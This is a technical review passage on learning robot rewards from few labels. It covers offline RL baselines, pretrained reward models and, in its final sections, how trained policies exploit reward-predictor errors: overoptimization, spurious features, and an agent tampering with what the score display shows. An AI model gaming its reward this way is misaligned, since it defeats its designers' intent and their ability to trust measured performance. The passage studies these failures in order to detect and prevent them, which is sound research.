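| Open door | other tasks | 14.5 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Close door | other tasks | 4.0 | 12.3 | 99.3 | 48.3 |

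Filling in missing rewards with zeros can work because an unlabeled recording still shows what happens after each action. In a maze where only reaching the goal earns a reward, zero is also the correct label for most steps. Suppose a labeled step at the goal has a reward of 1, and the recorded path to it is 100 unlabeled steps long. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning gives the start of that path a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. The policy can then learn the whole route from one labeled reward. Yu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this benefit is greatest in long tasks, because the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to it.

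The direction of the errors also matters, because training pushes the policy toward actions whose rewards are overestimated. Yu and colleagues set the lowest possible reward to zero, so labeling a step zero can underestimate its reward but never overestimate it, whereas a reward predictor can do either.

Yu and colleagues checked the unlabeled data and found that around 60 percent of it succeeded at the task, so the zeros were not all correct labels for failed episodes.

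Using zeros for missing rewards does harm when it lowers the apparent value of a good action more than that of a bad one. Suppose flinging the towel earns 8 points and dragging it earns 4. The recordings contain 1,000 flings, 10 of them labeled, and 100 drags, 50 of them labeled. With zeros for the rest, flings average 0.08 points and drags average 2, so training favors dragging. A predictor with even a rough estimate of a fling's value would avoid this mistake.

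Yu and colleagues found a case where filling in missing rewards with zeros did worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. They used 10,000 labeled steps from a mediocre hopper policy and a million unlabeled steps from a random one. Filling in zeros scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for training on the labeled data alone and 38.9 for using the true rewards. Keeping only the unlabeled steps with a high estimated value raised the score with zeros to 33.2.

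On the door-closing task, the success rate was 99.3 percent with predicted rewards and 12.3 percent with missing rewards set to zero. It was only 48.3 percent with the true rewards, so reward accuracy cannot fully explain the predictor's advantage over zeros.

These results are weaker evidence against reward prediction in general than they first appear. In the hopper and ant tests, the predictor was trained only on labels from an expert, so it had little chance to learn what reward bad behavior earns. Yu and colleagues themselves suspected that it generalized poorly from so few labels. Żołna and colleagues took care to keep their predictor from memorizing its labels, and it clearly beat a flat reward similar to UDS on three of four tasks.

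### Good policies from wrong rewards

The second, stronger challenge comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023). In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they replaced every reward in a set of recordings with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms. On the hopper, policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had made the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

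Their explanation depends on both the algorithms and the data. An offline learner can't try an action to see what happens, so most offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead outside the recordings. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the recordings contain nothing after a fall. A policy that stays within the recorded states for a long time therefore has to keep the robot upright, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct".

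Assuming the worst about outcomes missing from the data can outweigh even a reversed reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the worst possible value is −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. If the reversed reward is −0.5 for each step of hopping, hopping forever has a value of −50. Falling after ten steps gives about −4.8 for those steps. The learner has no data on what follows, so it assigns the worst possible value, which after discounting is −100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −90.4. The total is about −95.2, which is lower than −50, so the learner keeps hopping.

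If the learner instead treated the fall as the end of the task, with no reward or penalty afterward, falling would be worth only −4.8 and it would choose to fall. Li and colleagues removed these final steps from the hopper and two-legged walker data when they trained on wrong rewards.

They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving a constrained problem, which is to maximize the given reward while staying within the recorded states and actions. If every policy that meets the constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. This can happen in several ways:

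- Episodes stop when something goes wrong, so the longer recordings show better behavior.
- An expert made the recordings, so staying within them means copying the expert.
- Failed attempts run out of time, while successful ones count as lasting forever.

Yu and colleagues' hopper results fit this account. Training on only 10,000 labeled steps from a random policy gave a score of 9.6. Adding a million expert steps, all labeled with zero reward, raised the score to 95.9, compared with 102.8 when those steps had their true rewards. The correct labels covered only poor behavior, so most of the gain must have come from the actions in the expert recordings.

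True rewards still mattered in much of Li and colleagues' data. When recordings come from many different policies, an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad, and training on wrong rewards generally gave worse results. Every episode of the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate quality. In most cases, training the half-cheetah on wrong rewards did no better than behavior cloning or the policy that made the recordings.

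The algorithm also mattered, since CQL failed with wrong rewards on almost all the walker data. Yu and colleagues used CQL, so the survival instinct may not explain all of their results.

The towel robot's recordings are more like the half-cheetah's. If they include both drags and flings, all of the same length, a policy can stay within the recorded behavior by doing either. It needs rewards, true or predicted, to learn which is better.

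### What a fair test needs

A reward predictor should be judged by how much it improves on what the algorithm learns from the same data without it. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested this on 17 standard datasets by training policies on the true reward, on zero everywhere, and on the average reward everywhere. On one hopper dataset, the true reward gave a return of 1,152 and the constant average gave 1,193, so even a perfect predictor would have shown no benefit there.

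Shin and colleagues measured how much each task depends on reward as

(true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial),

where "true" is the return with true reward. The trivial options are zero reward, average reward and a random baseline, and the result counts as zero if one of them beats true reward. They kept the five tasks that scored 20 percent or more for their main tests. Two mazes scored about 87 and 86 percent.

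The same idea can be used to judge a predictor by how much of the gap it closes between the best result without a predictor and the result with true reward. Taking the better of behavior cloning and flat reward as the starting point for Żołna and colleagues' four tasks, the predictor closed 13 percent of the gap on the box task, 73 percent on insertion, 25 percent on slide and 52 percent on stacking. It closed the smallest share on the box task, even though its result there came closest to the result with true reward.

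Each baseline answers a different question:

- True reward shows the best that the algorithm can be expected to do with perfect labels, although a predicted reward that is easier to learn from can beat it.
- Zero reward everywhere shows how much the recordings and the algorithm achieve on their own.
- Random reward shows whether the policy can withstand meaningless differences between steps.
- Reversed reward shows whether the algorithm responds to reward at all.

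A test with some true labels also needs a run that uses only the labeled episodes and another that sets the missing rewards to zero. Behavior cloning is worth including as a comparison because it needs no rewards.

By this standard, prediction with very few labels succeeds most clearly in Shin and colleagues' smaller maze. There, a constant reward scores about 13 on a scale where the random baseline scores 0 and true reward scores 100. With 10 to 15 comparisons, their predictor came close to the result of training on a million true rewards. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons were not enough. A program made these comparisons, but Shin and colleagues also recruited six people to teach the goal in the larger maze. The best version of their method then scored 122.6, against 134.6 with true reward.

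Training policies for opposite goals on the same recordings is another good way to check whether the labels matter. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a pole on a moving cart, each 200 steps long. They used these to train one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it counterclockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun in each direction for about 72 steps per episode. The trained policies spun it clockwise for 128 steps and counterclockwise for 190. A bias in the recordings could favor one direction but not both, so the labels must have made the difference.

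A test can also leak information about the reward by accident. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that a learner can infer something about the task from an episode that ends when the robot falls, even if it never sees a reward. They made all episodes the same length and replaced the early endings with a penalty that the learner had to discover from the labels. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. Their results are therefore less open to the objection that the test leaked the reward than many later offline results.

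Testing a method at a single label budget gives little information about how many labels it needs. If it performs the same with 20 labeled episodes as with 160, either 20 are enough or the labels don't matter, and only a run with no labels can distinguish the two. The budget should include every label used to fit the predictor, choose it, or tune its settings. Experiments should also vary the amount of unlabeled data, because Yu and colleagues found that filling in missing rewards with zeros helps less when there is less unlabeled data.

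The methods being compared also have to choose their labels in the same way. Well-chosen labels can be as useful as a much larger number of random ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the benefit of choosing labels well could easily be mistaken for the benefit of a better predictor.

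## How do pretrained representations reduce the labels needed?

A reward predictor that starts from raw camera images has to learn both how to recognize a towel and its folds and which folds the expert prefers, all from the same few scores. A pretrained encoder handles the recognition. An *encoder* is a neural network that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called *features*. It has already been trained on a large collection of other data, usually without rewards. The encoder stays frozen, and the labels are used only to fit a small model on top of it, called the *head*.

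Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, use an image encoder called DINOv3, whose small version has 21 million parameters. A color image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and DINOv3 can summarize it in 384. The towel robot could average these 384 features over the frames of an attempt, which gives one vector φ per attempt. A *linear head* then predicts the score as

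R̂ = b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₃₈₄φ₃₈₄,

so the labels have to determine 385 parameters and not millions. The learner can also compute the features of all 10,000 attempts once and store them, after which refitting the head takes seconds.

### Why the number of feature directions matters

Suppose the true reward really is a weighted sum of k features, plus label noise with variance σ². If the number of labels n is well above k, fitting the weights by least squares adds a squared error of roughly

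σ² × k / n

to each prediction. Every fitted weight picks up a little of the noise in the labels, worth about σ²/n, and there are k of them.

If the expert's scores vary by about one point, keeping this extra error to typically a quarter of a point takes 16 labels per weight. A linear model would need 80 labels for five features, 6,144 for 384 features, and 12.6 million for the raw pixels of a single image. Once the encoder has reduced the image to features, the number of pixels no longer affects how many labels are needed. The same is true of the number of words in a language model's answer.

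The towel robot has 80 labels for fitting, far fewer than 6,144, so a frozen encoder alone is not enough. The fit also depends on attempts differing mainly in a few *directions*, meaning weighted combinations of features that change together. Ridge regression uses this. If μ measures how much the labeled attempts vary along a direction, a penalty of λ makes that direction count as μ / (μ + λ) of a weight. If ten directions have μ = 90, all the others have μ = 0.1, and λ is 10, each of the ten counts as 0.9 of a weight and each of the others as about 0.01. The 384 features together then count as fewer than 13 weights.

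The penalty favors directions in which the features vary a lot, whether or not the expert cares about them. If the color of the towel changes the features much more than a small crease does, the predictor will learn about color first. An encoder therefore saves labels only if the reward depends on directions in which its features vary a lot. Some regression methods instead look for the few relevant features, and the number of labels they need grows roughly as k × log(d), where k is the number of relevant features and d is the total number. For 5 relevant features out of 384, that is about 30 labels, ignoring constants.

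A head can also be much larger than a linear one. Krack and colleagues wanted to capture the positions of objects, so they used the features of every small image patch instead of a single summary of the image. Their head combines these features with an encoded text instruction and has more than two million weights between two of its layers alone. They trained it on 169,018 steps labeled with rewards from a simulator. Keeping more features reduces the risk of missing something important, but it also raises the number of labels needed.

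### Four ways to adapt a pretrained model

A linear head can only reweight the pretrained model's features. *Full fine-tuning* updates every parameter of the model, so it can create new features. *Low-rank adaptation*, a compromise between the two, freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. *Zero-shot prompting* gets a score from a pretrained model by describing the task in words, without fitting anything.

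The table compares them for a model whose layers each have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, with a correction of rank 32.

| Method | Weights the labels have to fit | Main risk with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,097 in total | The features omit something the expert cares about |
| Low-rank adaptation | 262,144 per layer | The correction fits peculiarities of the training episodes |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million per layer | The model memorizes the labels and loses useful features |
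| Zero-shot prompting | None | The model's standards differ from the expert's |

The number of weights in a model is only a rough guide to the number of labels it needs. A fine-tuned model starts from good parameters, and a short training run with small steps keeps it near them, so it can learn from far fewer labels than it has weights. Zero-shot prompting needs no labels for training, but checking its scores still requires some.

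A few examples may help more in a prompt than in training. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked a model whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. The model was right 42 percent of the time when it received only the current image, and 100 percent when it also received images of the start and of the finished task. This test covered only one task, and the finished-task images came from a video generator the researchers had adapted with three to five expert videos. When they used the same number of videos to fine-tune an existing reward model, the resulting policies improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

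### Robot labels against no robot labels

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model was given a video and the instruction, and scored the episode from 1 to 5. People had verified the correct scores. Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned two of the models themselves on 45,072 scored episodes, updating everything except the vision part. No task description appeared in both the training and the test episodes.

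Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of robot labels reduced the average error of a small model with 8 billion parameters from 0.89 to 0.67 points, the best result of the 22. It reduced the error of a 4-billion-parameter model from 1.03 to 0.85. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from August 2025, was prompted without any fine-tuning on those labels and did only slightly worse than the best model, with an error of 0.69.

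The kind of label mattered too. Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues scored as 5. To get failures, they paired the same videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, or cut the videos short. When they left out these artificial failures, the smaller model's error was 1.45, worse than the 1.03 it had before any fine-tuning. This is probably because nearly every other low score in the training set came from one robot platform, so training did little to teach the model to give low scores on the others. Its error on episodes from that one platform hardly changed.

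In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took successful videos from 24 datasets and labeled each frame with its position in time, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so they needed no human scores. They then adapted one 8-billion-parameter model in three separate ways, mainly with low-rank adaptation, and compared each version with the same model prompted zero-shot. The average error in estimating progress fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but accuracy in judging whether a task was complete rose only from 69.2 to 69.4 percent.

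An error of 0.30 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible values, as the training frames were, a predictor that always predicted 0.5 would be off by 0.27 on average. The order of the scores was more useful than their size. On episodes from the starting policy, the adapted model ordered about 80 percent of pairs the same way as the simulator's own measure.

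*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), released in October, has the clearest test of whether robot labels help on unfamiliar robots. Chen adapted a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 episode records, training a rank-32 correction and keeping the vision encoder frozen. On 268 new episodes from a robot that was also in the training data, adaptation raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) from 88.1 to 95.2 percent. Of these episodes, 80 came from two tasks absent from the robot-specific training, and the adapted model was right on 74 of them, compared with 73 for the original.

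Adaptation gave no benefit on 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The chance that a random success scored higher than a random failure was 0.890 with adaptation and 0.900 without. It was 0.847 for a version adapted without a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's answers, which suggests that adaptation without the penalty damages the model's existing abilities. Each version had only one training run.

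### From accurate scores to good policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether reward predictors that are more accurate on recorded episodes also train better policies. In simulation, they saved a reward predictor at several stages of its training and used each version to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it was 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, using three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

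| Reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, zero-shot | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With no labels from either task, RoboReward provided 64 percent of the improvement that human labels gave on the first task and 88 percent on the second. The more accurate predictor also produced the better policies, although the comparison covered only two predictors and two tasks.

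Results from other laboratories are less favorable to RoboReward. Wu and colleagues started with a simulated robot policy that succeeded 55.6 percent of the time and trained it separately on different rewards. RoboReward lowered the success rate to 53.4 percent, while their own progress predictor raised it to 58.9 percent and the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7 percent. The ranking is uncertain because they trained only one policy per reward, and results varied by one to three points between evaluations of the same policy. Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 12 simulated tasks, where RoboReward and other pretrained predictors did worse than their own method. That method also includes a separate reward for exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the scores. On three real-world tasks, they found that RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near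 successes from actual successes.

Much of the conflict may come from differences in how RoboReward was used. Lee and colleagues trained it to score finished episodes and used it that way on the real robot, while Wu and colleagues had it produce a new score every ten steps. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, tested 27 predictors on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that scoring whole episodes and scoring steps are separate abilities. The tenth of episodes that RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. But RoboReward was the worst of the specialized predictors at detecting when a robot lost progress, and its score stayed the same in about three quarters of the intervals in which the state of the task changed.

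Krack and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks from the predictor's own training set and always included the true success signal. The predictor only supplied an additional reward at each step, γR̂(s′) − R̂(s), which encourages progress and, in theory, leaves the best policy unchanged. Policies could solve most tasks with this addition or with the simulator's detailed reward, but not with the success signal alone. This shows that predicted scores can speed up learning when the true success signal is available, but the test did not examine whether they can replace it.

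RoboJev's 95.2 percent accuracy makes it useful for sorting recordings. But Chen did not train any policies, so the result does not establish that a policy could safely learn from RoboJev's scores.

### Counting the labels behind the predictor

A predictor that needs no labels for a new task may have needed a very large number beforehand. These belong in separate columns.

| Study | Labels used to train the predictor | Labels from the new task | Result on the new task |
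|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 45,072 episode scores | None | 50% and 80% success, against 75% and 90% with human labels |
| Krack and colleagues | 169,018 simulator rewards | None | 51% of pairs in the right order, against 93% on training tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | Frame times from 24 datasets, no human scores | None | 58.9% success, against 60.7% with true reward |
| Chen | 52,598 episode records | None | No better than before adaptation |

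The low figure for Krack and colleagues comes from testing the predictor on drawer closing after training it on drawer opening. The figure is partly an artifact, because the simulator's reward for closing the drawer is mostly all-or-nothing while the predictor's scores are gradual. On expert episodes, the predicted order agreed much better with the true order.

In Lee and colleagues' real-robot test, each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per episode, so the human labeler had to judge at least 86 episodes. The pretrained predictor replaced all of these labels, but the success rate was 25 percentage points lower on one task and 10 points lower on the other. At 86 labels per task, the predictor would have to be used on about 524 new tasks to save as many labels as went into its training. The real break-even point comes sooner because software generated many of the training labels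 from existing recordings, which is much cheaper than an expert's time. But a laboratory with a single towel-folding robot benefits only if somebody else has already paid for the pretraining.

Some predictors also need large amounts of data for each new task. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that SARM, an earlier predictor, used more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding T-shirts.

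RoboJev also depends on labels that are easy to overlook. Models such as GPT-6 Astra labeled 10,216 of Chen's training episodes, so RoboJev indirectly learned from those models' training data and mistakes. Chen used more labeled episodes to choose the strength of the adaptation and to calibrate the probabilities. Chen also could not rule out that the original model had seen some of the test videos during pretraining.

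### Where pretrained features fail

More labels cannot make up for information that the features leave out. If the encoder gives the same features to a smooth fold and to one with a faint crease, the difference between their labeled scores acts as label noise in training. Several predictors built on the same encoder would all miss the crease and agree on a wrong score.

The camera view can also leave out information the predictor needs. When Liang and colleagues used a view that hid the decisive part of the scene, nearly every predictor became less accurate, and none had a way to flag that the view was insufficient. Predictors can also miss visible details. Even those that responded best to objects placed in the wrong location detected at most half of these mistakes. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the predictor checks the location against the instruction.

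Visual overfitting is the opposite problem, in which the score depends on details that should not matter. Xu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on robot videos tend to memorize the appearance of their training scenes, and then give wrong scores when the same task looks different. A head fitted to 80 attempts with a white towel may rely on features that change when the towel is blue. They instead track points on the gripper, the object and the target, and compute the reward from how these points move relative to each other. With so few, carefully chosen inputs, five demonstrations were enough to learn a reward that still worked with new positions, camera angles and objects. The method still depends heavily on the pretrained networks that find and track the points, and the positions of a few points would not reveal a stain on the towel.

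Scores can also vary erratically between neighboring states. With a linear head, the change in score between states x and x′ is at most

‖w‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

the length of the weight vector times the distance between the features. Scores therefore change smoothly if similar states have similar features and the weights are small. A prompted model that writes its score as text has no such limit, and Xu and colleagues consider prompted scores too inconsistent over time to serve as step-by-step rewards.

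Small errors in predicted scores can hide the progress made in a single step. Suppose the towel robot makes 0.01 of progress per step, and each predicted score has an independent error of about 0.05. The difference between two neighboring scores has an error of about 0.07, seven times the real progress. Over 50 steps, the real progress is 0.5, but the error of the difference is still about 0.07. A predictor can therefore be good at comparing the start of an attempt with its end but useless for judging a single step. Liang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The best predictors ranked whole episodes well, but the median specialized predictor predicted a loss of progress in a quarter of the one-second intervals in which the robot was advancing.

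### What would show a real saving

All four studies report main results from predictors trained on one full set of labels. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of their set, but this changed the kinds of labels as well as the number. Such results can show that a pretrained predictor is accurate, but measuring how many labels pretraining saved requires an experiment that varies the number of labels and swaps the encoder while keeping everything else the same.

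For the towel robot, the learner could fit the same kind of head to 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labeled attempts with each of three encoders. The first would be pretrained on general images, the second would have the same design but random parameters, and the third would be pretrained on general images and then also trained on robot rewards. All three would get the same labeled attempts, and the experiment would repeat the whole procedure with several random selections of attempts. Plotting the true return of the resulting policies against the number of labels gives one *learning curve* per encoder. If the random encoder needs 400 labels to reach a return of 6 and the general one needs 50, general pretraining saves 350 labels at that level of performance. If the encoder also trained on robot rewards needs 40, that extra training saves only 10 more labels, though it used tens of thousands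 of robot labels itself.

The curves should extend far enough to show where they level off. With 50 labels, a pretrained encoder may do better than a network trained on the towel images, but with 2,000 it may do worse if its features omit something the other network would learn to detect. The curves should also include a run with no labels, as should any test of label needs.

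## Why do policies find the predictor's errors?

Training makes a policy more likely to do whatever the predictor scores highly, including behavior that scores highly only because the predictor is wrong about it. *Predictor exploitation* is when a policy gains predicted reward through these errors rather than through better behavior. It can happen without intent and without the policy containing any information about the predictor.

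The predictor's errors can come from chance, from behavior unlike any labeled episode, from features that accompany reward without causing it, or from the policy's influence over what the predictor observes. Each source leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

### Selection among noisy scores

Suppose the towel robot makes 100 equally good attempts, and the predictor scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The attempt with the highest score ranks first only because of its error. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the top attempt's score is too high by about 0.25 points on average. This average error is 0.15 points with 10 attempts and 0.39 with 10,000.

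This does no harm when all the attempts are equally good. When they differ, let T be the amount by which an attempt's true reward exceeds the average, E the predictor's error, and P = T + E the predicted gain. If T and E are independent and normal with mean zero, the average of T among attempts with a given P is βP for some constant β. The remainder, T − βP, is uncorrelated with P, so

Cov(T − βP, P) = Var(T) − β × (Var(T) + Var(E)) = 0,

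which gives

β = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

β is the share of the predicted gain that is real. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 point and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, β is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. The best-scoring of 10 attempts then has an average predicted gain of 1.72 points and an average true gain of 1.38. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 3.62 and 2.90. The gap between predicted and true gain roughly doubles, but the true gain still rises.

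Variances cannot be negative, so β is never below zero, and choosing more strictly either raises the average true reward or leaves it unchanged. Independent normal errors therefore cannot explain the experiments described in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), in which true reward rose at first and then collapsed while predicted reward kept rising.

The result depends on its assumptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error be correlated with the true reward. With c = Cov(T, E), the share becomes

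β = (Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(E) + 2c).

β stays positive as long as true rewards vary more than errors do. But if Var(T) is 1, Var(E) is 4 and c is −1.5, β is −0.25, so true reward falls by one point on average for every four-point rise in predicted reward. Such a predictor gives worse attempts higher scores on average. Checking it against held-out labels should reveal this.

Errors can also have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of true rewards and have a sufficiently heavier tail, choosing ever higher predicted rewards eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started, because the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application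 to value alignment*, call the problem weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case, where the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outcomes and true reward falls toward its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models for language looked roughly normal on most of their samples. This suggests that the errors are not heavy-tailed, but does not prove it.

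A predictor fitted to a few labels may also have much larger errors on some kinds of attempts than on others. Suppose 99 percent of attempts are drags with an error of 0.5 points, 1 percent are flings with an error of 2 points, and true rewards vary by 1 point in both groups. Among attempts with a predicted gain of 3, about 7 percent are flings and the average true gain is 2.27. At a predicted gain of 5, about 90 percent are flings and the average true gain is 1.30. Stricter selection lowers true reward here because it picks a larger share of flings, which the predictor scores less reliably.

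To identify selection error, the expert can score some of the top-rated attempts from the same policy that produced the labeled ones. If selection is the only problem, the true gains of these attempts will fall short of the predicted gains by about the share that the predictor's errors on held-out attempts imply, and the overrated attempts will have nothing in common except being overrated.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of the problem to beat, using Bayesian statistics. With normal distributions, the correction multiplies every predicted gain by β. If all errors have the same variance, this corrects the scores but leaves their order unchanged, so the robot still picks the same attempt. If the variances differ, β differs between attempts, and the robot's choice can change. For example, if a fling's predicted gain shrinks from 3 points to 0.6 and a drag's shrinks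 from 1 point to 0.8, the robot picks the drag instead of the fling.

### Extrapolation beyond the labels

Training can also lead the robot to do things that none of the labeled attempts contain. The ridge regression example had labels for one to three smoothing strokes, and its predictor gave every further stroke the same value as the earlier ones. Suppose too much smoothing creases the towel again, so that x strokes have a true return of x − 0.1x². One, two and three strokes then earn 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. The best-fitting predictor of the form w × x has w = 0.74 and is off by at most 0.16 points on these labels.

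| Strokes | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.9 | −2.4 |

True return rises until the fifth stroke, so early training improves the policy. After that, predicted return keeps rising while true return falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

More labels in the original range would help little, because the curve differs from a straight line there by at most 0.16 points, while the expert's scores may vary by a full point. A single label at ten strokes would reveal an error of 7.4 points, but the predictor would also need a squared term to correct it. Refitting the same formula to all four labels would cut the weight to 0.09 and ruin the predictions for one to three strokes.

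Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "model insufficiency" for cases where a simple formula fits the observed range because the terms it omits are small there, then fails when optimization moves to a range where they are large. They distinguish this from a regime change, in which even a correct formula stops applying beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. A towel that tears after the eighth stroke would be similar, and no number of labels from gentler attempts would show that it tears.

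The expert can identify extrapolation by scoring a few attempts from each successive version of the policy. Error from extrapolation will be small for the early versions and grow as the policy moves away from the labeled episodes. Selection error would already appear among the top-rated attempts of the first version.

### Features that accompany reward without causing it

A predictor can also rely on the wrong feature. Suppose each clean fold is worth 4 points, and in every labeled attempt the robot pats the towel once after each fold. The formulas 4 × folds, 4 × pats, and 2 × folds + 2 × pats all fit the labels perfectly. Ridge regression with a small penalty favors the last one, which splits the weight evenly. A predictor using that formula gives ten pats without any folds a score of 20, although the true reward is 0. The pats are a *spurious feature*, because they predict reward in the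 labeled data but do not cause it.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how much damage such features do when labels are plentiful. The three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and added varying amounts of random action to get episodes of varying quality. A program labeled pairs of episodes by comparing their true rewards. The predictor was trained on 52,326 of these comparisons, and its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form, so the labels may cover only 324 episodes. Tien and colleagues tested the predictor on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other episodes, then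 trained policies for a million steps.

The table compares policies trained on the predictor with policies trained on the true reward. Each figure is an average over three runs, and each pair lists the predictor-trained policy first.

| Task | Predictor's test accuracy | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | −42.7 and −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
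| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 and 124.0 | −27.4 and 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | −47.2 and 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In all three tasks, the predictor gave the worse policy the higher score. The policies therefore failed even though training had taught them to get predicted reward.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the actions, but episodes with high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds. The predictor gave speed a small positive weight, and spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the labeled data. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the policy improved greatly, and it performed worse as they left more of them in.

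The feeding policy failed because of a relevant input, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so this difference predicted reward about as well as the distance did. The predictor gave more reward as the difference decreased, even below zero, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. This error is closer to extrapolation, and removing irrelevant inputs did not fix it. In the scratching task, neither more labels nor a larger network produced a working policy. Performance improved greatly only when the predictor received an extra input indicating whether a successful scratch had occurred.

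A separate feeding test showed that the predictor may need information that the policy can do without. When the predictor could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the predictor could observe everything. A policy that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time.

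Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the labeled data. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti followed up in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) with six small grid-world tasks, each with a deliberate spurious feature. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded episodes mostly go straight to the goal and end there, still water predicts success, and a predictor may reward the agent for stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a particular position or color in 90 percent of the training cases.

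Chen and colleagues compared ordinary preference learning with a method that picks the most informative episodes and places each one in a complete ranking. On a water task with a row of lava to cross, the ordinary method's return averaged 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, while theirs averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The results varied so much because some runs learned the real goal and others the spurious one, so the outcome depended partly on chance. Their method had the highest average on five of the six tasks, though they say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong.

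Changing a feature while keeping the quality of the behavior the same can show whether the feature is spurious. In the towel example, the learner would compare the predicted scores of attempts with the same folds but different numbers of pats. If the predicted scores differ and the expert's do not, the number of pats is a spurious feature. This test requires someone to suspect the pats first. Tien and colleagues found candidate features by calculating how much the predicted reward changed with each input.

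### Influence over what the predictor observes

Christiano's 2016 essay includes a game in which standing beside the score display makes the score look higher. An agent that learns from how the score looks can gain predicted reward by moving next to the display, without scoring any points.

Suppose a display reading of 8 usually means a true score of 8, but a true score of 5 also looks like 8 from beside the display. If the predictor's input shows where the agent is standing, the predictor can learn to correct for the distortion from labeled episodes in which the agent stood there. If the two cases look identical in the input, its best prediction is their average, which is 7.85 if 95 percent of the labeled episodes that look like 8 have a true score of 8.

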